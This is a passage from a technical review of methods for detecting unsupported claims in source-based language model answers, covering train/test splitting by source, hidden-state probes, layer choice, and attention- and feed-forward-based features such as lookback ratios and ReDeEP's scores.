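A small set of examples that matches the detector's intended use can be better than a much larger one that doesn't. Rathmayr and colleagues trained some probes on question answering without a source, using 428,619 examples for the Qwen readers and 100,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. They based the labels on how much each answer's words overlapped with a reference answer. Their main probes had only 15,090 training examples, but their AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.16 to 0.24 higher.

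The comparison is imperfect because the question-answering probes were also set up differently. They used the full hidden state instead of 512 compressed numbers, took it from a different layer, and ran on reader models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. When the main probes also used the full hidden state, the gap was 0.080 to 0.208. That gap still combines the effects of a missing source, a different meaning of the label and different kinds of text, so we can't tell from it which mismatch matters most.

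In a cleaner comparison, Singh and colleagues trained one classifier on five datasets, including RAGTruth, and a second of the same design on the RAGTruth examples alone. The second had roughly a fifth as much training data, about 40,000 fewer examples, but its AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.013 to 0.023 higher for every reader model.

### Keeping each source on one side of the split

A test score is informative only if the test answers are new to the classifier. Choosing test answers at random doesn't ensure this when several answers share a source. RAGTruth has six answers for each source. If a developer randomly puts 90% of all the answers in training, nearly every test answer will share its source with at least one training answer, because the chance that the other five answers are all in the test set is about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

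Suppose a dataset has six answers about each of three restaurants, and a random split puts four of each six in training.

| Restaurant | Unsupported answers in training | Test answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | unsupported, unsupported |
| B | 2 of 4 | unsupported, supported |
| C | 0 of 4 | supported, supported |

A classifier that learned only to recognise restaurants could score every answer about A at 0.75, every answer about B at 0.50 and every answer about C at 0. The test answers form nine pairs of one unsupported and one supported answer. The classifier would rank eight pairs correctly and tie on the ninth, which counts as half, for an AUROC of 0.94. It would reach this score without comparing any answer with its source, and it would do no better than chance on a new restaurant.

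In real data, a restaurant record with several empty fields may lead most of the generators to make unsupported claims, so unsupported answers cluster around certain records. Answers about the same restaurant also repeat its name and details, which probably makes their hidden states similar. Two generators may make the same mistake in nearly the same words, and the classifier could then memorise it.

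RAGTruth's official split avoids the problem because Niu and colleagues randomly chose 150 sources per task for testing and put all six answers to each one in the test set. Researchers who make their own split risk reintroducing the problem. Chen and colleagues guarded against it by splitting their training and validation data by source.

Singh and colleagues say only that they used "a stratified 70/15/15 split throughout", meaning training, validation and test sets with similar proportions of some property, usually the label. They don't mention keeping answers from the same source together, and it appears they didn't. Their RAGTruth training set has 10,563 answers, exactly 70% of the 15,090 in the official training set. Every source has six answers, so a split by source would have produced a multiple of six, which 10,563 isn't. At least one source must therefore have answers both inside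 and outside their training set, and a random split would have divided nearly all the sources this way.

Tan and colleagues split their data 90/10, keeping the proportion of unsupported examples similar in both parts. They don't say whether they kept questions about the same financial report together, or whether they divided answers or individual sentences. If they divided sentences, most validation sentences had neighbours from the same answer in training. Their test on GPT-4.1 mini may also reuse training questions, because that model and Qwen3-0.6B appear to have answered the same 3,000 questions. They don't say whether they excluded questions that the classifier had already seen with Qwen's answers.

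Nobody appears to have measured how much shared sources inflate these scores. The effect may be small for a simple classifier. When Rathmayr and colleagues tested unfamiliar generators, keeping the test sources out of training barely changed their result. But they designed that experiment to measure the generator's effect, so it is weak evidence about shared sources. A classifier that can memorise more could also benefit more from them.

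A developer can avoid the problem with almost no extra work by giving each source an identifier and splitting the data by identifier rather than by answer, so that every answer and sentence stays with its source. Near-identical documents, such as two versions of one news story, should share an identifier. The same grouping should apply to any validation data used to choose a layer, a classifier or a threshold.

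## Features from hidden states

Once the labelled answers are split by source, the next step is to turn each one into features. The reader model's hidden states contain far too many numbers to use directly. Qwen2.5 3B has 36 layers and 2,048 numbers per hidden state, so a 100-token answer produces over seven million numbers. The usual method keeps one layer and averages its hidden states over the answer's tokens, which leaves 2,048 numbers.

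### From text to features

Rathmayr and colleagues join the source, question and answer with a fixed template that puts the marker "Response:" before the answer. The template must be the same in training and in use, because each hidden state depends on all the tokens before it. The reader must also run at the same numerical precision in both. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used different precisions in training and testing, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

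They shorten any input longer than 4,096 tokens by removing tokens from the end. No RAGTruth test input is that long, but with longer sources this would remove the answer, which comes last. A developer with long documents should shorten the source instead.

After the forward pass, the program keeps one layer's hidden states for the answer tokens only. The hidden states for the source and question don't depend on the answer, and including them in the average would reduce the answer's contribution. With a 900-token prompt and a 100-token answer, the answer would contribute only a tenth of the average.

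If h₁ to h_T are the hidden states of the answer's T tokens, their average is:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

Averaging gives every answer the same number of features, however long it is, and the classifier needs a fixed number. The program then standardises each dimension j of the average:

zⱼ = (h̄ⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that dimension across the training answers. Standardising matters because training penalises large weights to limit overfitting. If one dimension has a standard deviation of 50 and another has 0.5, the second needs a weight 100 times larger for a typical change in it to move the score as much. The penalty depends on the squared weight, so it would be 10,000 times larger. Without standardising, the classifier would rely more on dimensions whose values vary widely, whether or not they were informative.

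The means and standard deviations must come from the training answers alone. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) built similar probes for questions about company filings and recalculated these values within each training fold, so the held-out answers did not affect them.

### Averaging or reading one token

Rathmayr and colleagues tested the choice of tokens and layer on 5,000 answers from RAGTruth's training set. They used five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest until every answer had been tested once. The table shows AUROC for each reader.

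| Features | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer average, best layer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Answer average, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last token of the answer | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

These scores are comparable only with each other. The finished detectors scored higher on the test set, but they trained on three times as many answers. Each of the two single-token rows uses the best layer for that token, but averaging still beat the second-last token by 0.100 to 0.123. Averaging also scored higher in all 28 combinations of reader and layer that Rathmayr and colleagues tried.

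Other researchers favour using the hidden state of a single token. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which averaging hidden states across tokens did worse. The argument is that the last token can draw on the whole answer, while the hidden states of earlier tokens reflect only part of it because they cannot use later tokens.

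The results in *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) fit this view. With Llama 3.3 70B, a probe on the last token at one layer scored 0.751 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 0.911 on HaluBench, which mixes questions from several fields. The best single layer with averaging scored 0.718 and 0.898. Answer length may explain the disagreement. TruthfulQA answers are usually one short sentence, so the last token is close to the claim, while the error in a long RAGTruth answer may be 100 tokens before the last one.

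The last token is also unreliable when a model keeps writing after it has answered. Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether two film directors had the same nationality. The model began with "No" but concluded that the answer was yes. Reading the last token of the first sentence instead improved the average AUROC of every detection method they tested. That works for short answers, but on a news summary it would leave out everything after the first sentence.

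Averaging, by contrast, can dilute the signal from a short error. Suppose a dimension rises by 1 on the six tokens of a wrong date and doesn't change on the answer's other 114 tokens. The average rises by only 0.05. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes max pooling, which takes the highest value of each dimension across the tokens, so the rise would remain 1. However, max pooling also preserves unrelated spikes, and longer answers have more of them. Rathmayr and colleagues compared averaging only with single tokens, so max pooling might do better on RAGTruth. Averaging over each sentence separately would also reduce dilution, if sentence labels are available.

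### Why the last prompt token did so badly

Rathmayr and colleagues' probes were close to guessing on the last prompt token, which comes just before the answer, but other researchers have predicted errors before the model writes anything. *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024) used a model's hidden states over a question to predict whether it would answer correctly from memory. Accuracy was mostly about 70% or more, against 50% for guessing. For Llama-2 7B on general-knowledge questions, it was 71.8% from the question alone and 72.8% with the answer included. Wang's probes on company filings, where the model had a source, reached AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.72 at the last prompt token.

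In both of those studies, the probe used the hidden states of the model that was about to answer. Those states can reflect how hard the question is for that model, and they directly affect its answer. The reader model in Rathmayr and colleagues' study did not write the answers. Its hidden state at the last prompt token is also the same for all six answers to a RAGTruth prompt, so the probe must give them all the same score, even if GPT-4's answer is supported and Mistral 7B's is not.

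Shared prompts don't fully explain a score of 0.52. Data-to-text prompts produce far more errors than the others, so a probe that only recognised those prompts would score about 0.72 on the test set. One possible explanation for the lower score is that the 5,000 answers in the experiment came mostly from one task.

The signal in Wang's study may also be weaker than it looks. In a pilot with 800 questions, a probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights scored 0.625. That copy had learned nothing, so the probe must have used surface features of the text. Even if the signal is strong, a score computed before the answer exists can only indicate that an error is likely, because there is no answer text to check yet.

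### Which layer to use

A forward pass computes every layer, so a developer can store the averaged vector from each layer and compare the layers later. Storing these vectors for RAGTruth's training set takes about 4.5 gigabytes with Qwen2.5 3B. The comparison should use cross-validation on the training data, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, so that the test set doesn't influence the choice of layer.

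Published results disagree about the best depth. The table gives it as a share of the way from the first layer to the last.

| Study | Reader | Task | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B | RAGTruth | 57–58% |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | RAGTruth | 50% |
| Wang | Llama 3.1 8B | Company filings | 50% |
| Wang | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Company filings | 67% |
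| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | Trivia, mathematics, medicine | 68–69% |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3 32B | Trivia, mathematics, medicine | 89% |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama 3.3 70B | TruthfulQA | 80% |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama 3.3 70B | HaluBench | 85% |

Rathmayr and colleagues found the best layer just past the middle, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu found it in the upper third. On HaluBench, their AUROC rose from 0.741 at 20% depth to 0.862 at 60% and 0.898 at 85%, the deepest single layer they tested. The two results are compatible because the readers and tasks differ. Llama 3.3 70B is five times the size of Rathmayr and colleagues' largest reader, and TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, not whether a source supports them. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's probes were near chance on RAGTruth, so their results can't be used to choose a layer for that dataset.

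Both searches were also incomplete. Rathmayr and colleagues tested seven layers in the upper half of each reader, and the best one for Llama 3.1 8B was the lowest of the seven, so a lower layer might have been better.

The best layer comes latest in the largest models in the table, but the evidence that size affects its position is weak. The task also matters. Mrykhin and Malykh found a median best depth of 68% for trivia and 89% for medical questions. The model itself may matter too, since the best layer in Llama 3.1 8B was about halfway through the network in two quite different studies.

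Choosing a layer slightly away from the best one usually lowers AUROC only a little. For Llama 3.1 8B, using a layer two thirds of the way up lowered Wang's AUROC by only 0.013. Using the final layer is riskier, since it lowered AUROC by 0.054 to 0.078 for Rathmayr and colleagues, although Wang's scores stayed roughly level from two thirds of the way up to the end. A common explanation is that middle layers represent meaning, while the last layers prepare the prediction of the next word.

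Wang and colleagues used this idea to choose a layer without labels. They estimate each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its vectors vary. This dimension tends to peak once in the middle layers and again near the end, and they choose the layer at the first lasting peak. This gave average AUROCs of 0.725 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.853 for Mistral 7B across five question-answering datasets. Choosing the layer by the probe's loss on validation data gave 0.725 and 0.846.

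Their method had a clearer advantage on summaries, scoring 0.608 against 0.591 with Llama and 0.771 against 0.712 with Mistral. It is worth trying when there are too few labels to compare layers reliably. It saves little time, since comparing all 32 layers by validation loss took only about 30 seconds.

### Combining layers

A developer can join the vectors from several layers instead of choosing one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tried using the changes between layers as features, in a detector called DRIFT. It averages the answer's hidden states at each of four layers, from 60% to 85% of the way through the model. For each of the six pairs of layers, the features are the difference between the two averaged vectors, their cosine similarity (how closely they point in the same direction) and the length of the difference. With Llama 3.3 70B, this makes 49,164 features.

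On that model, DRIFT scored 0.915 on HaluBench, compared with 0.898 for the best single layer treated the same way. The gain is small, but it appeared with all ten random seeds. Joining the vectors from three of the layers worked at least as well as taking differences. The table shows average AUROC over 12 models.

| Features | TruthfulQA | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, last token | 0.706 | 0.879 |
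| Three layers joined, averaged tokens | 0.718 | 0.883 |
| DRIFT, four layers, averaged tokens | 0.669 | 0.879 |

Joining the vectors beat DRIFT on TruthfulQA for all 12 models. This makes sense because a linear classifier on the joined vectors can already compute any weighted sum of the differences between layers, which is also a weighted sum of the layers themselves. For the same set of layers, DRIFT adds only the cosine similarities and lengths, two numbers per pair. Joining layers may be worth trying once a single-layer detector works, but taking differences doesn't seem worthwhile.

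### Sparse autoencoders

One number in a hidden state usually reflects several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number in the longer list represents one recognisable concept, so a developer can see which concepts led the classifier to flag a claim.

Dubanowska and colleagues compared such features with raw activations on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2 7B:

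| Features | Questions | Data-to-text | Summaries | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations, logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |

The sparse features did better than raw activations on one task and worse on the other two. The comparison is rough because the raw-activation probes read only the last token, while some of the sparse classifiers used the highest value across the whole prompt and answer. The published figures are labelled AUROC, but they appear to be balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on unsupported answers with that on supported ones. If so, they measure how accurately each detector classifies answers at one threshold, not how well it ranks them.

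Two other papers are more favourable to sparse features. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a detector for source-based answers that max-pools each sparse feature and keeps the features most informative about the label. Max pooling suits sparse features better than ordinary hidden states because a feature that is nearly always zero produces few accidental spikes. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that a detector using only 100 sparse features outperforms detectors that use ordinary activations.

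Selecting a few features may therefore work better than keeping 4,096, as Dubanowska and colleagues did. But a developer also needs a sparse autoencoder trained for the chosen reader and layer. Unless explanations are important, ordinary hidden states are the better place to start.

### Measuring how each layer changes the hidden state

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single number per layer. For each token, the method compares the token's attention weights on the other tokens with a second set of weights, which measure how far the layer's update moves the token's hidden state towards each of theirs. Attention probably drove the update if the two sets match, while the feed-forward layer probably contributed more if they differ. The score for each layer is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, which is zero when they are identical. The method averages each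 layer's scores over the tokens and passes the averages to a small neural network.

This produces at most 42 features for the three models tested, which should make it harder for the classifier to memorise its training data. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with SAPLMA, the early hidden-state probe, on four question-answering datasets. Their method had the higher AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons, and its average advantage across all 12 was 0.025. When they removed a third of the layers at a time, removing the middle third reduced performance most on three of the four datasets.

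### Training extra input vectors

Mrykhin and Malykh's prompt embedding probes, published in August 2026, add a few trainable vectors to the reader model's input, usually five at the beginning. Training adjusts these vectors and the classifier together but leaves the reader's weights fixed. Every later token can attend to the vectors, so they can work like a learned instruction to check the answer. For Qwen3 8B, five vectors and the classifier have only 24,577 trainable parameters in total.

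The extra vectors raised AUROC by 0.005 to 0.113 over an ordinary linear probe across three datasets and three sizes of Qwen3, and the gain was statistically reliable in eight of the nine cases. Training is much slower than for an ordinary probe, which can reuse stored hidden states, because every change to the vectors requires another pass through the reader. Training took about 85 minutes on one H200 GPU for Qwen3 8B on trivia questions, and about 27 hours for Qwen3 32B on mathematics problems.

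These experiments tested whether answers were correct, not whether a source supported them. The ordinary probe also read only the second-to-last token. On RAGTruth, switching from that token to an average over the answer raised AUROC by at least 0.100, a larger gain than the extra vectors gave in seven of the nine cases. Averaging also needs far less computation, so it makes sense to try it first and then test whether trained vectors improve on it.

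## Features from attention and feed-forward layers

Averaged hidden states give the classifier thousands of numbers with no defined meaning. Features from attention heads and feed-forward layers can each measure something specific, such as how much a head attends to the source or how much a layer changes the predicted next word. If unsupported claims appear when a model uses its source too little, these features should show this more directly than averaged hidden states do.

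### The lookback ratio

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, proposed the best-known attention feature. For each answer token, a head spreads weights that add up to 1 over the text so far. The lookback ratio compares the average weight on a source token with the average weight on an answer token:

A_source = total weight on the source / number of source tokens

A_answer = total weight on the answer so far / number of answer tokens so far

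lookback ratio = A_source / (A_source + A_answer)

Here are two made-up sets of weights for one head, with a source of four tokens and two answer tokens so far.

| Weights on source tokens | Weights on answer tokens | A_source | A_answer | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

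In the first row, the source receives 60% of the attention, but the ratio is below one half because that attention is spread over more tokens. The ratio therefore depends on length. When the answer has reached 50 tokens, a head that gives 90% of its attention to a 1,000-token source has a ratio of 0.31. If the source has 3,000 tokens and still receives 90% of the attention, the ratio is 0.13.

Chuang and colleagues had Llama-2 7B write 1,000 news summaries and answer 2,655 questions from supplied passages, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported text. They averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of the output, which gave 1,024 features, and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this classifier with others trained on hidden states. The table shows the AUROC of each, using hidden states from layer 28 of 32.

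| Text to classify | Trained on | Tested on | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked stretches | Questions | Questions | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Marked stretches | Questions | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Marked stretches | Summaries | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Marked stretches | Summaries | Questions | 0.820 | 0.847 |
| Eight-token windows | Questions | Questions | 0.871 | 0.973 |
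| Eight-token windows | Questions | Summaries | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Eight-token windows | Summaries | Summaries | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Eight-token windows | Summaries | Questions | 0.660 | 0.588 |

The windows are the more realistic test, because the start and end of an unsupported stretch aren't known in advance when a detector is deployed. In this test, hidden states did much better on the task the classifier had trained on, and lookback ratios did better on the other task. However, an AUROC of 0.66 is poor for either purpose.

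More attention to the source doesn't always indicate a supported answer. In the trained classifier, some heads had negative weights, so a lower lookback ratio in those heads raised the predicted probability that the text was supported. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads keep the answer consistent with itself. Including them helped a classifier trained on questions and tested on summaries, which scored 0.828 with the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign and 0.754 with the 100 most positive heads. Averaging over all heads would lose this distinction, so it's better to give the classifier each head's ratio separately.

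A classifier that uses each attention head as a separate feature is specific to one reader model. Chuang and colleagues transferred their detector from Llama-2 7B to Llama-2 13B by using a linear regression to predict the smaller model's 1,024 ratios from the larger model's 1,600. On marked spans in answers to questions, the transferred detector scored 0.806, compared with 0.933 for one trained on the 13B model. Training a new classifier is therefore the better choice if the labelled answers are still available.

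*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one kind of feature at a time. With Llama-2 7B, lookback ratios classified 83% of examples correctly on news summaries and 75% on HaluEval, compared with 74% and 76% for hidden states. With Vicuna 7B, lookback ratios were more accurate on both, by 9 and 6 percentage points. However, the hidden states came from the last layer, which is often a poor choice. The paper's formula for the ratio, as written, counts attention to all earlier tokens, not only those in the source.

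### Attention to the passage alone

Lookback Lens treats the instructions and the question as part of the source. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025), in *AggTruth*, count only attention to the passage that the answer should rely on. They tried four ways to turn a head's weights on the passage into one number:

- **Sum** adds up the weights. In the example above, it gives 0.60 for the first row and 0.20 for the second.
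- **Entropy** measures how widely the head spreads its attention.
- **CosSim** measures how similar the head's pattern of attention is to those of the other heads in its layer.
- **JS-Div** measures how far the head's pattern is from the layer's average pattern.

The summed attention to the passage tends to fall as an answer grows, because some attention goes to each new token instead. To offset this, Matys and colleagues add the passage's share of the total text length at each token as a feature.

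Attention weights are easy to match to the wrong token. When a model generates a token, it computes the attention weights before choosing that token, so they can't depend on the choice. Features for a token should come from the next step, when the token is part of the input. With a separate reader model, the program avoids this mistake by using the attention weights computed at each answer token's own position.

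Matys and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-3.5 mini and Gemma 2 9B, using eight-token windows and labels from GPT-4o. They trained on one set of questions or summaries and tested on three others. The table shows AUROC for Llama-2 7B.

| Trained on | Tested on | Hidden states, layer 24 | Lookback ratios | AggTruth Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | HotpotQA (questions) | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.723 |
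| Natural Questions | XSum (summaries) | 0.625 | 0.643 | 0.670 |
| Natural Questions | CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 0.629 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | XSum (summaries) | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.706 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | HotpotQA (questions) | 0.707 | 0.523 | 0.724 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Natural Questions | 0.628 | 0.521 | 0.660 |

Matys and colleagues retrained the lookback detector with their own prompt. When trained on summaries and tested on questions, it performed close to chance, whereas Chuang and colleagues had reported 0.660 for the same pair of datasets. The change in prompt wording may explain the difference, because the lookback ratio includes attention to the prompt's instructions, but Matys and colleagues didn't test this.

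AggTruth's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Matys and colleagues tried several methods of selecting heads and reported the one with the best results on the test sets. For the detector trained on Natural Questions, that method kept about half of the heads. With all heads, AggTruth Sum scored 0.582 on XSum, well below the lookback detector's 0.643. A developer who selects heads using validation data might not get the same advantage.

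No way of combining the weights was best for every model. JS-Div did best overall with Llama 3.1 and Phi-3.5, while the plain sum did best with Gemma 2. Hidden states were sometimes clearly better. A Llama 3.1 detector that used them scored 0.860 on HotpotQA after training on summaries, compared with 0.766 for JS-Div. In the same test, Gemma 2's final-layer hidden states scored only 0.316, which means the classifier ranked most pairs of windows in the wrong order. Matys and colleagues recommend the sum as a default because it is the fastest to compute and the most stable across models.

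### Spectral features

Another approach treats each head's attention as a network whose points are tokens and whose links are weighted by attention. Spectral features are the network's eigenvalues, numbers that summarize its structure. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) thought errors might occur when information gets stuck at a bottleneck, which eigenvalues can reveal.

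Their method, LapEigvals, uses a matrix called the Laplacian. Computing eigenvalues is usually expensive, but tokens can't attend to later ones, so half of this matrix is zero and its eigenvalues are simply the numbers on its diagonal. Each token has one:

eigenvalue = average attention the token receives from itself and later tokens − attention it gives itself

Suppose a text has three tokens. The first can only attend to itself, so it gives itself a weight of 1. The second gives 0.6 to the first and 0.4 to itself. The third gives 0.5 to the first, 0.3 to the second and 0.2 to itself. The first token's eigenvalue is (1 + 0.6 + 0.5)/3 − 1 = −0.30, the second's is (0.4 + 0.3)/2 − 0.4 = −0.05, and the third's is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.

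The method keeps the largest eigenvalues from each attention head, up to 100 per head. This gives up to 102,400 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, which Binkowski and colleagues compress to 512 before fitting a logistic regression. Across six question sets, AUROC ranged from 0.791 to 0.889 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.693 to 0.832 for Llama 3.2 3B, and 0.777 to 0.872 for Phi-3.5. The Laplacian's eigenvalues outperformed those of the unmodified attention weights in 15 of 18 comparisons.

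These results provide little evidence about whether the method detects unsupported claims, because the labels record whether GPT-4o mini judged an answer correct. The experiments also compared LapEigvals only with other attention-based methods. The method treats source and answer tokens alike, so with a long prompt, most of the eigenvalues would largely reflect how the prompt's tokens attend to one another. A developer could try keeping only the eigenvalues of answer tokens, but the answer must have at least as many tokens as the number of eigenvalues the method keeps.

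### The external context score

The features so far measure how a head distributes its attention, regardless of what the source says. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score that also compares the answer's content with the text a head attends to. Tan and colleagues use the chunk-level version of this score in InterpDetect.

The external context score (ECS) takes three steps. The program splits the source and the answer into chunks, usually sentences. For each answer chunk and each attention head, it finds the source chunk that receives the most attention. It then converts both chunks into vectors, r for the answer and c for the source, and calculates their cosine similarity:

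ECS = (r · c) / (‖r‖ ‖c‖)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A high score should mean that the answer sentence closely resembles the text the head attended to.

In InterpDetect, the two vectors come from a separate text encoder, bge-base-en-v1.5, so the reader model only determines which source chunk is used. Heads that select the same chunk therefore have the same ECS. The prompt in Tan and colleagues' published example has five chunks, so the 448 heads can produce at most five different ECS values for each answer sentence. The first chunk appears to be the instruction to answer the question, not part of the financial report.

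Many attention heads give a lot of attention to the first token, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) criticize ReDeEP's ECS for including instructions and for mixing attention to evidence with attention to the sink. Their version considers only source tokens and measures attention to the first token separately.

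Cosine similarity is also a weak test of support. The ultrasound answer's sentence about 3D scans has nearly the same words as the sentence it misreports, so an encoder would probably give the pair a high score. ECS is better suited to catching claims about subjects the source doesn't discuss.

### The parametric knowledge score

The second score from ReDeEP is the parametric knowledge score (PKS), where "parametric" refers to knowledge stored in the model's parameters. It measures how far a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next word. The program takes a token's hidden state just before and just after the feed-forward layer and converts each into probabilities for every possible next token, as the model normally does only after its last layer. Researchers call this conversion the logit lens. PKS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities,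 p and q:

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

Suppose the reader model has reached the word "between" in the ultrasound answer, and only three next words are possible.

| | "20" | "24" | "30" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the feed-forward layer (p) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| After the feed-forward layer (q) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average (m) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

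The first sum is 0.2 × log₂(0.5) + 0.6 × log₂(1.5) + 0.2 × log₂(1), which is −0.20 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.15. The second sum has the same value, so PKS is 0.15. It would be 0 if the layer left the probabilities unchanged, and 1 if it moved all the probability from one word to another. The program averages the scores over the tokens in each answer chunk.

In this example, the layer moves the prediction away from 24, the correct start of the range for the best pictures. If it had moved the prediction from 20 to 24, PKS would still be 0.15. PKS measures how much a layer changes the prediction but not whether the change agrees with the source.

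The logit lens is another weakness because it converts much earlier hidden states to probabilities using a step the model learned for its final ones, so the probabilities may not mean much. Dassen and colleagues call it an unreliable proxy and instead measure the length of the vector that the feed-forward layer adds.

With Qwen3-0.6B, InterpDetect uses 476 features. Of these, 448 are ECS values, one for each of the 16 attention heads in each of the 28 layers, and 28 are PKS values, one per layer.

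### How the scores relate to unsupported claims

Sun and colleagues examined both scores in Llama-2 7B, using RAGTruth's training answers. Average ECS was higher for supported answers in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads. Average PKS was higher for unsupported answers, especially in the later layers.

Tan and colleagues found similar results with Qwen3-0.6B on financial questions. In every head, ECS was higher on average for supported sentences and correlated negatively with the unsupported label. PKS was higher for unsupported sentences in nearly every layer except the last, and it correlated positively with the unsupported label in the later layers.

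The agreement among all 448 heads is less impressive than it sounds. If supported sentences generally resemble the source more, the encoder will give them higher scores whichever chunk a head picks. A simple check would be to score each sentence by its similarity to the closest source chunk, without using the reader model. If this score predicted the label equally well, the attention heads would be adding nothing to ECS. Tan and colleagues don't report such a test.

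One of ReDeEP's main findings was that, in Llama-2 7B, the heads whose ECS was most closely related to unsupported claims were often copying heads, which tend to make a model repeat the token they attend to. A head's copying score had a correlation of 0.41 with its difference in ECS between supported and unsupported answers, and 0.46 with the strength of its relationship to the label. Sun and colleagues therefore used only selected heads and later feed-forward layers in their detector. Tan and colleagues found no such link in Qwen3-0.6B, so they calculated ECS for every head and left the selection to later steps.

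The two studies used different models, datasets and ways of calculating the copying score, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. InterpDetect also used an outside encoder for both chunks, which would make differences between heads harder to see. Whatever the cause, a developer can't assume that the heads that mattered in Llama-2 will matter in another model.

### Why a correlation doesn't identify a cause

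ReDeEP attributes unsupported answers to later feed-forward layers adding too much stored knowledge, which overrides what the copying heads have retrieved from the source. A higher PKS for unsupported answers fits this explanation, but also fits others. For example, names and numbers may lead to large changes in prediction because they are hard to guess, and generators may also get them wrong more often. PKS would then be higher in unsupported text even if the feed-forward layers did not contribute to the mistakes.

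Sun and colleagues tried to test causation by adding noise to the copying heads' attention and amplifying the selected feed-forward layers, then measuring how well the model predicted the words of supported answers. Its predictions worsened more than when they interfered with other heads and layers. This shows that these components matter for predicting supported text, but not that they produce unsupported claims, since damaging any important part of a model should worsen its predictions.

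In a second, more relevant experiment, Sun and colleagues strengthened the copying heads and weakened the selected feed-forward layers when ReDeEP's score was high during generation. GPT-4o then judged the answers somewhat more truthful. This is some evidence for the theory in the Llama models they tested, but they changed both components together, so the improvement could have come from the attention heads alone.

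Tan and colleagues conclude that hallucinations "arise from" over-reliance on stored knowledge, but their correlations can't establish that cause, even for the answers that Qwen3-0.6B wrote itself. The causal claim makes even less sense with a separate reader model, because the reader's feed-forward layers had no part in writing the answer.

Dassen and colleagues have since questioned the theory for generators too. They had Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B use up to 15 documents to write reports with citations, then compared the correct citations with the incorrect ones. The feed-forward layers changed the hidden states more at correct citations. The researchers suggest that these layers were confirming the evidence with stored knowledge. In the 3B model, the attention and feed-forward updates also pointed in similar directions at correct citations, but in the 8B model their directions were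 closer to unrelated.

Dassen and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict ReDeEP, because they measured a single token, the citation number, and the length of an update doesn't indicate how much it changes the predicted word. Their dataset was also small, with 93 incorrect citations from one model and 107 from the other. But their result shows that strong feed-forward activity isn't a general sign of error.

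Lu, Lu and colleagues argue in *TPA* that a conflict between stored knowledge and the source does not fully explain unsupported claims. They divide each token's probability among seven contributors, including the user's question and the words already generated. The evidence on attention is more consistent. Shi, Xie and colleagues found in *CoDA* that supported and unsupported tokens diverge in the middle-to-late layers as attention to the relevant context weakens.

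### Eighteen signals in one detector

Singh and colleagues combined attention, feed-forward and several other kinds of measurement in one detector. They describe eighteen signals, some with a separate value for every layer or head.

| Signals | What they measure |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | Size of the hidden state at each layer; each head's attention to the source; entropy of each head's attention; size of each feed-forward layer's output |
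| 5–7 | Next-word predictions at four depths; how predictable the answer is; combinations of source attention and feed-forward activity |
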